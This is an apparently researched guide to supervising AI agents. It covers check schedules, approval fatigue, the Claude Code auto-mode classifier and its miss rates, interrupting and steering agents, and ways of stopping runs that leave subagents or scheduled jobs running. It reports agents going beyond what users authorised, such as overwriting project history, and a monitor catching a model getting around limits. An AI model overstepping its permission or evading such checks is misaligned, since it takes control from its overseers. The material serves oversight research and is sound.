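Checking only once, at the end, takes almost twice as much time overall as the other schedules, mostly because the agent builds so much work on an error before anyone notices it. Checking every 5 steps and every 10 steps take about the same time. Checking every 6 would take slightly less than either, at 101 seconds.

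More reliable agents need fewer checks. At 99% reliability per step, the totals for checks every 5, 10 and 30 steps are 75, 55 and 73 seconds, so checking every 5 steps is slightly worse than checking only at the end. At 99.9%, the totals are 61, 32 and 16 seconds, and a single check at the end is clearly best. Longer runs need more checks, because at 99% per step about 74% of 30-step runs are free of error, but only about 5% of 300-step runs.

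The result also depends on what the overseer does between checks. The model includes the agent's redoing time in her total, as if she sat waiting for it. If she is doing other work, she loses only the time for confirming and diagnosing. At 97% reliability, that is 77, 53 and 52 seconds, so checking every 10 steps takes only about a second more of her own time than a single check, and she gets the result sooner. But each check then interrupts her other work. If she needs an extra minute to get back into it each time, the full totals become 521, 340 and 312 seconds, and the single check takes the least time even at 97%.

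The model assumes that the user finds every error when she checks, but participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. An agent that has misunderstood which invoices count as open will repeat the mistake on every similar file, so an early check can be more useful than the table suggests. The formula does allow a different reliability for each step, and in a simulation with an error-prone stretch of steps, the model placed more checks there.

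### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using both approaches in all three. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They shortened completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

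The agents in this experiment were unreliable by current standards. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They set the reliability per step between 87.5% and 93%, which implies that only about a third of such runs would be free of error. In their sensitivity analysis of a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when reliability is 99%.

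Both runs in every comparison contained an error, which also favoured intermediate checks, because a check only adds time to a run without errors. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore have been smaller even with the agents of that period, and with more reliable agents it could disappear on tasks this short. An overseer can still use the model with current reliability figures for her own tasks, but she shouldn't expect to save 13.54%.

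She doesn't need to place the checks precisely either. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks, so choosing roughly the right number brings most of the benefit.

### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's auto mode

The model assumes that every check is equally careful, but people pay less attention to a request when they have just approved fifty like it, an effect called approval fatigue. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But it means that a user who reads each one carefully will seldom find a reason to refuse, and some users stop reading or turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports mentioned above, users had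 let the agent act without asking.

Anthropic built auto mode because the existing ways of avoiding permission prompts were unsatisfactory. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safe but must be configured for each new capability and doesn't suit work that requires network access. A setting that skips all prompts takes no effort but offers no protection. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user.

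Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The user can inspect the edits later through version control. The classifier reviews all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the runtime stops the model and asks the user to step in.

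In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The classifier has two stages. The fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid blocking that many harmless actions.

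The 17% is only about nine missed actions out of 52, and the figure comes from the company that makes the product. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, which didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. An approval that names the action and the target would make this mistake less likely.

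### Fewer prompts or more

The main argument for fewer prompts is that each remaining one is more likely to matter. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. An overseer asked to approve every action has to find those ten among 10,000 requests. At Anthropic's published rates, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If the runtime sent her only those 48, she would have good reason to refuse about one in six, which is often enough to make them worth reading. However, the other two dangerous actions would go ahead without her seeing them.

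Developers' accounts of their own habits support this argument. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier use explained little of this difference, but the survey can't establish the cause.

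Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so fewer prompts need not mean less supervision. The information an overseer sees may matter more than how often the agent asks her for approval. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which mark the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people.

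However, fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on automated review. A third set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money.

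The rules reduced prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. The implied figures for the other groups are about 40% with a prompt for every action and 46% with automated review. The rules were weak mainly because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

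This counts against the simplest version of the fatigue argument, in which people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully. The test is limited, because 18 prompts in one session are hardly comparable to hundreds over several weeks, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Yan's results also give only weak support for constant prompting, because people who saw every action still let about two fifths of the overreach through.

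Removing prompts therefore makes most sense when an action stays within the agreed limits and the overseer can easily undo it. For other actions, she needs better requests, and rules set in advance wherever she already knows the answer. If the invoice agent never needs to write to suppliers, for example, a rule forbidding it is better than one that makes the agent ask.

### Actions that should always wait

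Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that the agent can redo a wrong step. But an agent cannot take back an email that has reached the wrong customer, and a check ten steps later only reveals the damage. They suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is estimated to be.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much damage a mistake would do. The runtime blocks forbidden actions first, then lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. If the task calls for any of the following, the agent should wait for a person even when it has been right a thousand times before:

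- permanently deleting or overwriting data that has no tested backup;
- spending money or accepting a contract;
- sending or publishing anything to people outside the agreed group;
- changing a live system that other people depend on;
- using passwords or private data that the task didn't include;
- changing its own permissions, its logs or the means of stopping it.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

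An agent can ask about several files or payments in one request. The invoice agent can ask about all 38 deletions at once, provided the request lists them and the manager can strike out any she wants to keep. If she has gone home, the agent should finish whatever doesn't depend on her answer and leave the duplicates where they are until morning.

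## Changing the instructions while the agent is working

In the invoice run described earlier, the agent is archiving paid invoices dated before 1 January 2025. It has moved 640 of the 1,217 files on its list when the office manager learns that the auditors need every invoice from 2024 to stay in the main folder. She sends the message "Please use 1 January 2024 as the cut-off instead". Depending on the runtime, the agent may take this into account before moving the next file, after moving another fifty, or only after moving them all.

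### How a message reaches a running agent

The model receives input from the runtime only at the start of each step, so a message that arrives during a step has to wait unless the runtime cancels the step. Coding agents handle such messages in three ways, and several let the user choose which. A "turn" here means everything the agent does between a user's request and its final reply.

| Method | When the model receives the message | What happens to the current work |
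|---|---|---|
| Queueing | After the turn ends | The agent completes it under the old instructions. |
| Steering | Before the next call to the model within the turn | Tool calls already under way finish first. |
| Interrupting | Once the runtime has cancelled the current step | The work breaks off where it is. |

Replit, which offers an online coding agent, uses the terms "queue" and "steer" for the first two methods, and its agent steers by default.

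Steering messages can take time to reach the model. GitHub explains that a message to its Copilot agent waits in a queue until the next request to the model, although it also says the agent sees the message "in real time". OpenClaw also steers by default, and its runtime carries out all the tool calls in the model's latest output before it adds waiting messages to the working text. If the model has just requested 50 file moves at once, all 50 go ahead under the old cut-off. Yue's "Do not do that" would also have had to wait under this default, although the current documentation may not describe the version she was running in February.

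Interrupting gets the message to the model sooner but stops the work partway. According to Anthropic, pressing Escape in Claude Code interrupts the response so that the user can type, and pressing it twice opens a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session. OpenClaw has a mode that aborts the run and restarts with the newest message. Kiro, a command-line coding agent, lets the user cancel the current work while a steering message is waiting, so that the new instruction replaces the old one. Cancelling a step doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and rolling back the session can't recall a sent email.

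Queueing suits a request that doesn't affect the current work, such as a summary at the end. Steering suits a correction when a few more actions under the old instructions would do little harm, as with the manager's files, which the agent can move back. The manager should interrupt if the next action might be irreversible. She also has to know which method her Enter key triggers. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, Enter interrupted the run by default when the developers added steering as an option. She can test both the key and the stop word before the run.

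### Why "sent", "read" and "acted on" need separate signals

Once the manager has pressed Enter, her message appears in the chat, but that proves only that she wrote it. She needs three further pieces of information:

- Sent: the runtime has the message and is holding it. She can still withdraw it.
- Read: the runtime has included the message in the text it passed to the model. This doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly.
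- Acted on: the agent's tool calls, and the files themselves, match the new instruction.

The runtime can report the first two from its own records. The third needs evidence from the folder.

minacode, a small coding agent, separates "sent" from "read" on the screen. Messages below a dividing line are waiting, and each one moves into the log above the line once the agent has picked it up. Kiro shows waiting messages in a tray, where the user can delete them. If the manager has typed the wrong year, deleting the message is better than sending a correction after it. Kiro joins several steering messages and delivers them together, so the model would receive both years and have to work out which one applies.

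A single tick marked "delivered" would not show whether a message had joined the current task or was waiting for it to end. In minacode, a message joins the current task only if another model step begins, and otherwise becomes the next task. If the manager's message arrives while the agent is writing its final report, the agent will already have moved all 1,217 files and will treat the new cut-off as a separate job. Hermes Agent automatically switches from steering to queueing in some situations, such as when the message includes an image. A manager who attaches a screenshot of the auditors' email could therefore believe she has corrected the run when her message is still queued. The display should show which method the runtime used.

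Messages may also come from more than one person, and by default OpenClaw passes them on in order of arrival. The agreement for the invoice run lets the bookkeeper stop the agent but doesn't cover changing the cut-off date. The agreement should specify separately who can stop the run and who can change the task.

### What a good acknowledgement contains

The agent might reply, "Got it, I'll use 1 January 2024 from now on." This restates the date correctly, but "from now on" leaves the 2024 invoices that it has already moved in the archive, where the auditors won't find them. A better acknowledgement covers the work already done:

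- What changed: the cut-off is now 1 January 2024, starting with the next file.
- What stays the same: unpaid invoices and those missing from the ledger remain in the main folder.
- What the agent must undo: 180 of the 640 files it has moved date from 2024. It will move them back first.
- What remains: 460 files stay in the archive, and another 340 still have to go there.

The manager can compare these figures with the folder and use them to see how the agent interprets the change. If she meant the new date to apply only to suppliers the auditors are examining, 180 would look far too high.

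The agent can move the files back without further permission, because the agreement allows it to move files in that folder. In other tasks, undoing the work needs its own approval. If the agent had already told suppliers that their invoices were in the archive, a second email to them would be a new action with new consequences.

The manager also has to change the date in the pinned agreement. Otherwise, the runtime would restore the old cut-off after the next compaction. If the summary also omitted her later message, the agent would go back to archiving invoices from 2024 while following its pinned instructions exactly.

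### How well agents adapted in InterruptBench

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after they receive an update. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. A program checks whether the agent succeeded.

For each task, a language model rewrote the original request in three ways, and the researchers reviewed the results:

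- Addition: the first request lacks a detail, which the user supplies later.
- Revision: the first request contains a mistake, which the user corrects.
- Retraction: the first request includes an extra condition, which the user withdraws.

The first request and the update together always mean the same as the original task. Zou and colleagues let the agent finish a run on the incomplete or incorrect request. They then replayed the first 60% of that run's actions, inserted the update and let the agent continue. For comparison, they judged the run without the update by the same final goal.

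The success curve, SR(k), is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions after the update. For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 33% to 38%. The curves for all three kinds of update rose quickly for about ten actions and then levelled off.

The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with the update, calculated from the researchers' counts.

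| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The paper's appendix swaps the labels of two outcome categories for revisions and retractions. The table uses the definitions in the main text, which match the published curves.

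Without a revision, the agents almost always failed, so their later success depended on using the correction. The retractions are a weaker test because Opus completed 30% of these tasks without the update that was supposed to be essential. This suggests that many of the extra conditions made no difference to the answer.

Even the best model failed about 45% of the tasks after receiving an addition. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the interruption, since the tasks are difficult for the models anyway. The published comparisons don't include runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start, so they don't show how many failures the update caused.

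### What an update costs

Additions changed the average number of actions very little, from one fewer to 0.8 more, but the amount of text the models wrote varied much more. Haiku wrote an average of 1,699 extra tokens, or 44% more than without the update, while Sonnet wrote 22% more and Opus 8% more. Apart from a few tasks that failed only with the update, the increase for Haiku and Sonnet was largest in tasks that failed both with and without it. Haiku wrote an average of 2,624 extra tokens in those tasks.

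Other updates saved work. Every model took fewer actions after a retraction than without one, and Opus took about eight fewer. Revisions also shortened the runs of four of the six models. An overseer who withdraws an unnecessary condition may therefore get her result sooner, even if the agent would have succeeded anyway.

An update occasionally made results worse. With additions, each model failed one to five tasks that it had completed without the update, and with retractions, five to ten. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these failures.

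### Several updates and old assumptions

Zou and colleagues also rewrote the tasks so that the agent needed three updates, which could mix the three kinds. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 4% with no updates to 41% with all three, and Haiku's rose from 5% to 39%. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly, from 21.2% with two updates to 20.6% with three.

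Each message supplied information that the task required, so these increases don't show that frequent interruption helps an agent. A more useful comparison is between the final scores and those in the single-update tests, where the agent also ended up with a complete request. Haiku and Sonnet did about as well with three updates as with one. Opus scored 42% with three updates, down from 52–55% with one, and DeepSeek scored 21%, down from 26–30%. The first requests also differed between the two sets of tests, so this is only weak evidence that an overseer should combine her corrections into one message.

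The effect of timing is harder to judge. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and 55% to 57% when it came later. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late updates, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek match each other exactly on every website at three of the four update times. Haiku's figures also contradict those in the main comparison. The claim about weaker models needs corrected data before anyone relies on it.

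An agent can accept an update and still give the wrong answer. In one case, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent entered a starting point on the map and clicked "Go", the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent compared times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point, recalculated the routes and reported the difference.

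An overseer who read only the chat could easily miss this failure, because an agent can mention Randyland in its reply while using times from the old route. To catch it, she would need to see the starting point in the map's form. In a longer task, the old assumption may also remain in a saved file, a calculated total or an email draft. The agent should therefore identify every result that depends on the changed instruction and redo it.

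All six models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The tasks are also short, with a default limit of 30 calls to the model, and the updates add information without invalidating earlier progress. The tasks therefore hardly test a change like the manager's, which requires the agent to reverse 180 completed actions. Two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, use simulated users based on recorded coding sessions, which should reflect more realistically how people change their instructions.

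### How often people interrupt coding agents

The best evidence on interruptions in ordinary use comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

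Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, with these results:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Why Claude stopped itself |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) | To offer a choice between approaches (35%) |
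| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%) | To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) |
| They had enough help to continue alone (7%) | To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) | To ask for missing credentials or access (12%) |
| To change the requirements (5%) | To get approval or confirmation (11%) |

People seldom interrupted because they had changed their minds. Much more often, they supplied something the agent lacked or corrected a mistake. The lists aren't exhaustive, and nobody could check the classifications against the private conversations. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or asked them at the wrong time.

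*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 open-source projects. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions, and this rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The rate varied from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written.

Many interruptions came just as the agent was about to carry out a plan. The command that ends Claude Code's planning mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls in the collection, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. This is a good moment to redirect an agent, because it hasn't changed any code yet. Some of these users may have been declining a plan the agent had asked them to approve.

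Other interruptions came after the agent had started on the wrong work. One user asked it to update a project's README file, which explains the project to readers, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Baumann and colleagues also examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

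Users objected far more often after a turn had ended. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. A small language model identified these objections. It agreed with human judgement on only 79% of a test sample, and its instructions counted a change of direction as a correction, so the 46% isn't the share of turns in which the agent made a mistake. The figure still suggests that people usually wait for the agent to finish before correcting it, which takes little time when the median turn lasts about 20 seconds.

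The two studies differ on whether the user or the agent stops the work more often. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of the agent's question tool, which would miss questions in an ordinary reply, while Anthropic had Claude classify each stop. The users also differed, since SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. SWE-chat may also be missing sessions in which the user gave up and discarded all the agent's work, including some that ended with an interruption.

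### Four patterns of intervention

People who share a web browser with an agent can also take over and click for themselves. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing this on 20 tasks each, 10 standard and 10 of their own choice. They measured how often and how late each person stepped in, how much the person did themselves, and whether they returned control to the agent. They then used a program to divide the participants into four groups.

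| Pattern | When the person steps in | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late in the task | They tend to keep control and finish the task themselves. |
| Hands-on | Often, usually fairly late | Control passes back and forth. |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent completes most tasks alone. |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier | They make a short correction and consistently return control. |

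The program had to produce four groups, so the study doesn't show that there are exactly four kinds of overseer. With only 20 participants, some groups must be very small. The patterns are still useful because they show that people can intervene the same number of times for different reasons. For example, one person may step in once to correct the agent by choosing a date, then return control, while another steps in once and finishes the job because they have given up on the agent.

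Participants intervened to correct errors, to help with awkward page elements and to state preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some preferences emerged only while they watched. For example, they might ask for toothpaste without naming a brand, then see the agent choose one they didn't want. Listing every such preference in advance would be tiresome, so correcting the agent during the run can take less combined effort than agreeing on everything at the start.

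When a manager returns control to the agent, they need to restore their shared understanding of the work. If she moves 30 invoices herself and then lets the agent continue, the agent's list of remaining files is out of date. She needs to tell it what she changed, or the runtime needs to make it read the folder again before it acts. The pilots' exchange of "you have the flight controls" establishes who is in charge. A pilot taking over can also check the aircraft's current state on the instruments, but the agent may have only its old working text.

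Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would intervene. Their best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting that nobody would intervene. Unlike that rule, the model identified some interventions, but its F1 score for them was only 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of interventions that the model found with the share of its predicted interventions that were correct.

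In a later test, 16 people used an agent that decided when to ask for help based on such predictions. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the earlier participants had rated the original agent. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the researchers didn't assign people to versions at random, so novelty or differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement.

### Whether frequent interruption shows good oversight or failed grounding

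Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible because someone who no longer approves each action has to intervene in another way. A new user might refuse a command when Claude asks for approval, while an experienced user might let it start and interrupt it seconds later. Both corrected the agent, but only the second correction counts as an interruption. A fair comparison would count both refusals and interruptions in each group.

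Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input. Three quantities determine the interruption rate: the share of turns that go wrong (e), the share of those that the overseer interrupts (h), and the share of sound turns that she interrupts (f).

interruption rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Suppose two overseers each supervise 1,000 turns:

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
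|---|---|---|
| Turns that go wrong | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong turns interrupted | 80 | 80 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 10 | 10 |
| Interruption rate | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong turns missed | 20 | 220 |

The first overseer catches 80% of the problems and the second only 27%, although they interrupt equally often. A rise from 5% to 9% could likewise mean that people have become better at noticing errors, that the agent makes more of them, or that people have become less patient. Anthropic's figures for its own employees are easier to interpret because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures are consistent with the agent needing less correction, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and other changes in those months may have contributed.

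Interruptions within the same run can also have different causes. The user who repeated the README request had already given the agent that instruction, so the agent had either misinterpreted it or failed to follow it. The toothpaste buyer had a preference that the agent could not have known. The office manager received new information from the auditors, which no agreement at the start could have included. Only the first two cases suggest that the user and agent failed to establish common ground, and in the toothpaste case that may have been a reasonable risk.

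A useful record of interruptions would therefore include:

- whether the overseer's information was already in the agent's working text, known only to her, or new to her as well;
- what she could see when she decided to interrupt;
- how many actions the agent took between the mistake and the interruption, and how many it had to undo;
- whether the action she interrupted would actually have caused a problem.

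Researchers would also need to review a random sample of turns that nobody interrupted. Without it, they can't estimate how many errors the overseer missed or distinguish an inattentive overseer from one whose agent made no mistakes.

Researchers could test the role of grounding directly by giving people the same tasks and adding a read-back before the run for a randomly chosen half. If the read-back reduced interruptions without increasing the errors left at the end, people probably made many of the original interruptions to repair misunderstandings. If interruptions fell but more errors remained, the read-back may have made people less watchful.

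## Stopping the agent and establishing that it has stopped

A stop order has to work even when the agent has misunderstood everything else. An ordinary message may wait in a queue, and the model may not follow it, so a stop order needs a separate channel to the runtime that takes effect whatever the model does. The overseer also has to find out whether everything the agent started has stopped, which can take much longer than stopping the model.

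### Four kinds of stop

A stop button can do any of four things, and the overseer needs to know which.

| Kind of stop | What ends | What may continue | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The agent starts no new steps but keeps its place. | The action under way | The overseer wants to look before deciding. |
| Cancelling one action | A single tool call | The rest of the run | One command hangs or is wrong, but the task is sound. |
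| Ending the run | The loop that calls the model | Programs, other agents and scheduled jobs that the agent started | The overseer no longer wants the task done, or the agent has misunderstood it. |
| Withdrawing access | The agent's ability to use a system | The run, and any work the system has already accepted | The other stops are too slow or unreliable. |

Pausing suits a doubtful case because a false alarm only delays the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a whole run for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

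Cancelling a single action is the weakest way to stop an agent, because the model may treat the cancellation as a technical error and try to get the same result with a different command. If the overseer objects to the result, she has to say so or end the run.

Withdrawing an agent's access works even if its software is faulty, but some services accept an access token until it expires, even after someone has disabled the account behind it. Withdrawing access also prevents the agent from cleaning up after itself, so someone else has to be able to do that.

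### From the button to the last effect

Suppose an online shop's agent is emailing 4,000 customers to tell them their orders will be late. It has divided the list between two subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs. They pass the emails to an outside mailing service that sends 100 a minute. The agent has also scheduled a reminder for 18:00. At 14:00 the overseer notices the emails give the wrong delivery date and presses stop. By then the service has accepted 1,800 emails and sent 1,500.

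Her order has to take effect in several places:

1. The runtime receives the request. Nothing else has changed yet.
2. The runtime stops calling the model, though perhaps not at once. In an agent platform from the IT company T-Systems, the workflow checks for a cancellation only between iterations, so the current one finishes first.
3. The tool call in progress may outlast the run. The runtime can stop waiting for a reply while the program at the other end keeps working. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the manual for a small agent runtime's emergency stop, lists network requests already sent among its limitations.
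4. The subagents run in loops of their own. If the runtime ends only the main agent, they carry on passing emails to the service.
5. The reminder is stored in a scheduler, which will start it at 18:00 whether or not the agent still exists. For the same reason, ServiceNow, a maker of business software, advises administrators to switch off an agent's trigger so that it doesn't start again.
6. The mailing service still holds 300 emails. It will send them all in the next three minutes unless somebody cancels them there.
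7. The last effect is in the customers' inboxes. No stop can recall the first 1,500 emails, so those customers need a correction.

The software's confirmation usually covers only part of this path. According to Microsoft's *Stop a session*, a successful request to end a hosted agent session returns the code 204, "No Content". The overseer learns that the session has ended, but not what the session started elsewhere. Cloudera's *Stopping a workflow* describes a button that changes to "Stopping" and disappears once the workflow has ended. This lets the overseer distinguish the request from its result, but only for the workflow itself.

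Shutting down the machine that runs the agent has the same weakness. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several tools and services. They also said that withdrawing credentials needs more attention.

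In the shop's case, the overseer should probably withdraw the agents' access to the mailing service first, so that they can't add more emails. She can then use her own account to cancel the 300 waiting emails before ending the three agents and deleting the reminder. If she ended the agents first, the service might send all 300 emails before she could cancel them.

### Safe stopping points

A safe stopping point is a moment when the agent can stop without leaving a change half-made. The database migration described earlier had one after every batch, because each batch was a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Developers can create more stopping points by dividing long actions into smaller ones.

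No single transaction covers work in several independent systems, so stopping an agent partway can leave the work half done. For example, an agent moving a business trip to another day may have cancelled the old flight but not yet booked the new one. If it stops there, the traveller has no flight, and somebody has to book the new one or rebook the old one. Rebooking the old flight is a new action, which may cost money or fail because the seat has gone.

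The right choice depends on why the overseer pressed stop. If the meeting has moved again, the agent can wait for the new date and then complete the booking. If the agent was about to book a flight to the wrong city, finishing the booking would make things worse. If the overseer suspects someone has tampered with the agent, a person or a separate program should do the repair.

A single rule for unfinished work therefore isn't enough. The agreement made before the run can define an ordinary stop, which lets the agent continue to the next safe stopping point within a time limit, and an emergency stop, which interrupts the work immediately despite any damage this causes. The overseer chooses between them when she presses the button.

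A stop can also leave an outcome unknown. If the agent has sent the booking request but received no reply, its log can't show whether the traveller has a seat. Sending the request again might book a second seat. The overseer should check the airline's record before completing or reversing anything. Giving each request a unique reference number also helps, because the airline's system can then detect a repeat.

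The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with agencies from Australia and other countries. According to the web-agent company TinyFish, the guidance recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the trip, that would mean booking the new flight before cancelling the old one, even if the traveller briefly pays for both.

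### What acknowledgements cannot establish

An overseer who receives no confirmation can't tell whether her stop order was lost or the reply to it was. Adding more acknowledgements doesn't fully solve this problem. The database researcher Jim Gray explained why in 1978 with a story about two generals, which is now known as the coordinated attack problem.

The generals are camped on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn". He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so he needs a reply as well, and so on.

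No finite number of messages is enough. Suppose some procedure guaranteed that the generals attack together or not at all. Take the case in which they attack after the fewest successful deliveries, and imagine that the enemy had captured the last messenger to get through. The sender would notice no difference, so he would still attack, and the procedure guarantees that the other general would too. They would then attack together after one delivery fewer, which contradicts this case having the fewest. The procedure can therefore lead to an attack only if the generals would attack without any successful delivery, in which case the messages play no role in the decision.

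The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), described what the generals lack. If Eφ means that both know a fact φ, then common knowledge of φ is the endless series:

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on

Halpern and Moses proved that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, which means that both sides know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They also proved that communication over an unreliable channel can't create common knowledge, since each delivered message adds only one more level. People manage in conversation because they settle for understanding each other well enough for current purposes, which is a weaker standard.

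Stopping an agent is easier than coordinating an attack because the overseer and the agent don't need to act together. The agent can stop when it receives the first order, without knowing whether the overseer will learn that it has stopped. She needs only one confirmation from the runtime to know that the order arrived, but no procedure can guarantee that she will receive one.

When the overseer and the agent both want to change the same files, a cautious rule is that the overseer doesn't edit anything until she has confirmation that the agent has stopped, and the agent doesn't resume until she explicitly permits it. If a message is lost, both may wait needlessly, but they won't overwrite each other's work.

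### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

A stop message may never arrive, so the overseer can instead use a lease, which is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless it is renewed. The runtime lets the agent act only while its lease is valid, so the agent stops if no renewal arrives.

Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds, the runtime checks it only between actions, and the longest action takes 45 seconds. In the worst case, this happens:

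| Time since the last renewal | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent receives a renewal, and contact fails immediately afterwards. |
| Just under 60 seconds | The agent finishes an action. The permission is still valid, so the agent starts another, which takes 45 seconds. |
| Just under 105 seconds | The action ends. The runtime finds that the permission has expired and stops the agent. |

The agent may therefore run on for up to 105 seconds after contact is lost:

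longest run after contact is lost = length of the permission + longest action

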